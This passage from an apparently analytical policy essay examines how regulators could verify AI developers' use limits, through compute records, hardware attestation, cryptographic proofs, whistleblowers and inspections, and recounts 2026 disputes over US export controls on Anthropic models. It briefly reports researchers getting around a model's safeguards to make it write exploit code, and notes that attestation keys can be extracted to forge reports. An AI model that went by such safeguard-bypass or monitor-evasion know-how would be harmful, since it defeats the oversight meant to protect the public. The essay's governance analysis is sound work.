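The method is good at finding large projects. Suppose a developer secretly trains a new model with 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes about 29 days and draws roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, so the inspector can check the developer's records against the electricity bill.

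This check is nearly useless against small violations. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand-token answer, which takes one second on one of those chips. An employee could generate a hundred attack plans of that length on one chip in less than two minutes. The inspector also has to know about all the chips.

### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

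Hardware attestation would let an inspector rely less on the developer's records. The manufacturer puts a secret key into a chip at the factory. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. An outsider who verifies the signature learns which software was running. A developer could then show that every server handling a hazardous model had its filters and logging switched on, as long as the fingerprint covered those settings.

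Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with some version of this technology, and Apple uses the same idea so that iPhones send certain private requests only to servers running software that outsiders can examine. These products mainly protect customers' data from whoever runs the server. Their main weakness for checking a use limit is that the company under inspection runs the server. In 2025 researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to its memory, and could then forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer always has to its own servers. Seals, cameras and visits would help, but the regulator would then be inspecting buildings again. For now, attestation seems better at catching honest mistakes than determined cheating.

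A developer could use cryptographic proofs to show that customers use the same model that outside testers examined, without relying on a trusted chip. The developer first gives the regulator a fingerprint of the weights. The developer can then compute a proof that a particular answer came from weights with that fingerprint, and the regulator can verify the proof without seeing the weights.

Such proofs are still mostly a research tool because they take so much computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Newer methods are faster, and a regulator could ask for proofs of only a few answers chosen at random. But a proof covers only the computation that the developer submits, so it can't show that no other model was running or that nobody had copied the model.

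### Employees who report breaches

Employees sometimes know things that no log contains, such as why a manager decided to ignore an alarm. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report a breach and give those people somewhere to report it. The European Commission opened a confidential channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025, and EU law has protected people who report breaches of the Act since August 2026. American protection has more gaps, as California's narrow rule shows.

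Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a breach. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If only three people know, it falls to 14 per cent. Whistleblowers can't report a failure that nobody has noticed, such as a theft that left no trace.

Embedded assessors could be an easy channel for such reports, but OpenAI's terms make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with that employee. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, which helps if they know whom to ask for but does little for an engineer who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out. A regulator could reasonably require a private route for that engineer as a condition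 of leniency.

### Inspection against secrecy

Outsiders who can inspect a developer's secrets might also leak them. This gives developers a legitimate reason to limit inspection, though it is also a convenient one. METR has had two near misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group reached anything sensitive, and has increased its spending on security.

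Assessors can reduce the risk of leaks by taking less information away. METR (2026) describes precautions such as using code names for unreleased models, like "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI provide equipment for assessors to use on site, which should keep most of the data inside the company. The added risk also looks small compared with the existing risk from employees. If 1,000 employees have comparable access, six assessors increase the number of possible leakers by 0.6 per cent.

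Leaks to competitors are a separate worry. Anthropic said its redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason to keep evidence out of a public report, especially for anyone who fears a race, but not to keep it from a regulator. Inspectors of pathogen laboratories already see details that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI has accepted part of this reasoning, since Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment. A public authority that has relaxed a rule because of a use limit should get the complete findings too.

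Customers also have secrets to protect. A bank's requests to a flaw-finding model amount to a list of its weaknesses, which it won't want a stranger to read. The developer could run the inspector's search program on its own computers and show the inspector only the flagged sessions, with names removed. The inspector would then have to ask for a name whenever a session looked suspicious, and the bank should know in advance that this could happen.

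Cotra's objection is harder to meet. If the decisive evidence stays secret, other experts can't criticise it, and nobody can develop safety standards from it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and that right at least prevents a company from presenting a narrow assessment as a thorough one. Confinement should allow more openness than research on AI capabilities does, because a developer could publish how many people have access to a model, how many planted violations its monitors missed, and how long its staff took to notice a simulated theft, without helping a rival to train a better model.

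## Whether developers keep their promises and governments keep their concessions

An inspector may be able to confirm that a developer is keeping a limit today, but can't stop the developer from rewriting it next month. Governments also change their minds, and may tighten the rules on a company that has turned customers away in return for lighter ones. An exchange that has to last for years therefore depends on what each side would lose by walking away, and so far neither side has lost much by doing so.

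### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did.

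*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' original wording. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate, would have agreed on about half, so the scores involve a fair amount of judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

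The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple scored 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which had three criteria: keeping the weights in a secure environment, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who needed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, Google and Amazon met one, and nearly all the others met none. The paper gives the average for weight security as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it scores the data-analysis company Palantir at zero in the first and at 100 per cent in the second.

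A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing security in detail can help a thief. But at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The average of 92 per cent for labelling AI-made images and sound can also mislead, because half the companies made no models that produce them and had nothing to label.

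The audit is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could learn than of how many promises the companies broke. It also can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did. The lack of public information alone would be a serious problem for a regulator. If the White House had relaxed a rule in return for the promise on weights, more than a year later it would have found public evidence of any relevant measure at only five or six of the 16 companies. The score should be higher today, since California now requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

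Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show it has been met, fit the company that makes it, and be followed by a public report, for example after six months.

### Changes to companies' own frameworks

The leading developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to have in place before going further. These frameworks are more precise than the White House commitments, but the developers can change them.

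Several frameworks let the developer loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind had warned in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on what other developers did.

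The companies defend these clauses on the reasonable ground that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, a company that holds back loses customers and protects few people. But the clauses make every promise depend on the least careful competitor. If each of five developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. Each developer also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

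Anthropic has also narrowed its commitments without waiting for a rival. In May 2025, about a week before announcing stricter security for a new model, it changed its definition of that security to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. This exception is significant for anyone relying on confinement, because such employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

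In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change to its policy, dropping its original unilateral commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also thought that no company could achieve the strongest security, against determined governments, without help from the state.

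That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could have raised it just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. A regulator who had granted leniency because of the pause commitment would have lost the commitment just as models were becoming more dangerous.

Some changes have made the frameworks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in its 2026 version, and in one it disclosed that some of its filters had been off for eleven months. A rule against all revisions would have prevented these improvements too, which is a reason to prefer enforced self-regulation, where the regulator approves each change.

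California's SB 53 takes a small step in this direction. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for violating its published framework. But a company can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, and the maximum fine is only about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest company these duties cover.

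Clauses that let a developer loosen its safeguards if a rival moves first are less of a problem if the regulator writes a matching clause into the leniency. The ordinary rules should apply to the developer again from the day it loosens its safeguards for this reason. The developer could still decide that matching its rival was worthwhile, but the public would regain the stricter rules when it lost the use limit.

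### Executive Order 14409

The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 show how uncertain the government's side of an exchange can be. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

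The government argued that advanced AI brings new security risks that agencies need to handle together, and that it could address them without "overly burdensome regulation" that would slow American companies. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that many news reports misread the 30 days as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners' early access lasts, or set a date for public release. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

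The order also gave developers nothing they could rely on. One clause provides that the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, but under another, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### The order to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected defenders and Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

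US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The NSA, which was using Mythos, also lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

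Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the government had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

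The government's case is stronger than critics sometimes admit. A government that believes a product could help foreign spies break into its networks can't wait for Congress to write a law. If a company refuses an informal request, the government has to either compel it or do nothing.

The government's case was weakest on evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the safeguard problem only verbally. It argued that recalling a product over one narrow weakness would, if the same standard applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its later tests of the Amazon findings. The researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited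 a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

The clause of 2 June said only that one section of the order did not authorise licensing, and the order left agencies' other legal powers intact. Within ten days, Lutnick used one of those powers, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to require licences. This did not quite break the government's promise, but a company that had relied on the general impression of the order rather than its exact words would have been disappointed, much as a regulator who had relied on Anthropic's pause commitment would be.

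It is doubtful that the Act reaches this far. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls, because it covered people who only used a model and did not receive the technology itself. The Act also exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review, so a company has narrower grounds to sue.

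### The terms of the June agreements

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. These were about 100 organisations listed in an annex, along with their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

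OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day to about 20 customers, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI had told ABC News that the model did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, so the company accepted a restriction that its own framework did not require.

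On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

| Arrangement | What the company gave | What the government gave | What could be enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, 26 June | A commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" | Permission for the listed organisations to use Mythos 5 | The government could still punish unlicensed access by anyone else |
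| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | A launch to about 20 customers | Clearance for a broad launch after 12 days | No terms are public |
| Letter to Anthropic, 30 June | Undertakings to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity | An end to the licence requirement | The government could reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its undertakings, according to DW |

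In each case the government could withdraw its concession, but no published term lets the company enforce it. The concession to Anthropic still seems to have lasted, since the company has gone on to release stronger models, including Mythos 5.2. The government may have kept it because it valued the models or because Anthropic behaved as officials wished.

The public can't judge whether Anthropic has kept its side either. The company says it promised the government "expanded early access" to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. It gave no quantities or deadlines. Wang and colleagues would have trouble scoring promises this vague, and an official could easily accuse Anthropic of breaking one.

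### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

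In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records (60 pages) it had found on the AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government had used another 28 records, nearly all emails, to tell AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. It argued that releasing the material could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether it should be.

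OpenAI had described its June partners as customers whose participation it had "shared with the government", which sounds like a notification, but the government's description of the records suggests that it was approving names. The records run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, so the practice continued for more than two months after officials cleared GPT-5.6 for everyone. The document that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority is a May draft of the executive order, not a statute.

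### The charge of informal licensing

Think tanks on the left and right have concluded that the government now licenses advanced AI models without admitting it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a system in which approval is compulsory in practice.

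The administration can reply that OpenAI agreed to its request, that the controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and that officials never forbade a developer to train a model. These points narrow the charge but do not refute it. OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market, and refusing would have been a large commercial risk.

This may not even qualify as a licensing system, since an applicant for a normal licence can read the standard, submit evidence and appeal a refusal. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the June order the "worst version" of a licensing regime because officials acted after the release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

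Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in March a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Without published criteria for the June order, outsiders can't tell whether it was a security decision or a continuation of that dispute.

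Uncertainty about whether officials will keep their concessions matters as much to the exchange as any abuse. Suppose that confining a model costs a developer $40 million in lost sales, and that the promised leniency would save it $60 million. If the developer is sure of the leniency, it gains $20 million by accepting. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that officials will withdraw the leniency before it saves any money, the expected saving falls to $36 million and the developer does better to refuse. A government that keeps its options open therefore has to offer more for the same restraint, or use threats.

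### Making promises and concessions last

Publishing the terms would be the easiest improvement. The government has a fair reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and perhaps to withhold some customers' names. It has much less reason to hide how long a review lasts, what makes a customer trustworthy, or what happens after the 30 days. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* also recommends that any threshold, even a classified one, come with checks for material changes after a model's initial training and a power to update the criteria. Without such checks, a developer could get approval for one version of a model and then release a more dangerous one.

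The terms should also specify when a developer becomes entitled to keep a concession. For example, if the government raised no objection within its 30 days, the developer could release the model, and officials would need new evidence to reopen the case. The Amazon report might have counted as new evidence, but someone would have had to show that it revealed a danger other models did not pose.

An independent reviewer could have tested that in June. Anthropic needed only the report and a few rival models to make its comparison, and a neutral laboratory could probably have done the same within days. The laboratory would also need an agreed standard for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and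 how easily people could discover it. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell models themselves, so a public body should set the score at which the government acts.

Expiry dates would help both developers and governments. Lutnick's order applied until further notice, so Anthropic could not know how long it would last. Under the 72-hour limit that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed for emergency orders, the order would have lapsed on 15 June unless a court had extended it. Lighter regulation should expire too, so that a developer can't quietly drop its promised limits on use and still benefit.

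Penalties are harder to design because a fixed fine is soon too small. If breaking a limit earns a company $3 million a day, it can cover a $1 million fine in eight hours. A better penalty would withdraw the leniency, make the developer meet the duties it had avoided, and add a fine linked to its revenue. This penalty would grow with the value of the bargain. Fines can't hold a government to its word in quite the same way, but a law can require it to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require both, and possibly to give itself the power to override a restriction, while still giving the executive a temporary power to act.

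Anthropic also wants Congress to write the process into law. Other large developers may be less keen. Just Security argues that companies confident of their access to officials can gain more from informal deals than from comprehensive regulation, especially if being a "trusted partner" keeps smaller competitors out. If so, the companies with the most influence over the terms have the least reason to ask for binding ones, so Congress would have to insist on them.
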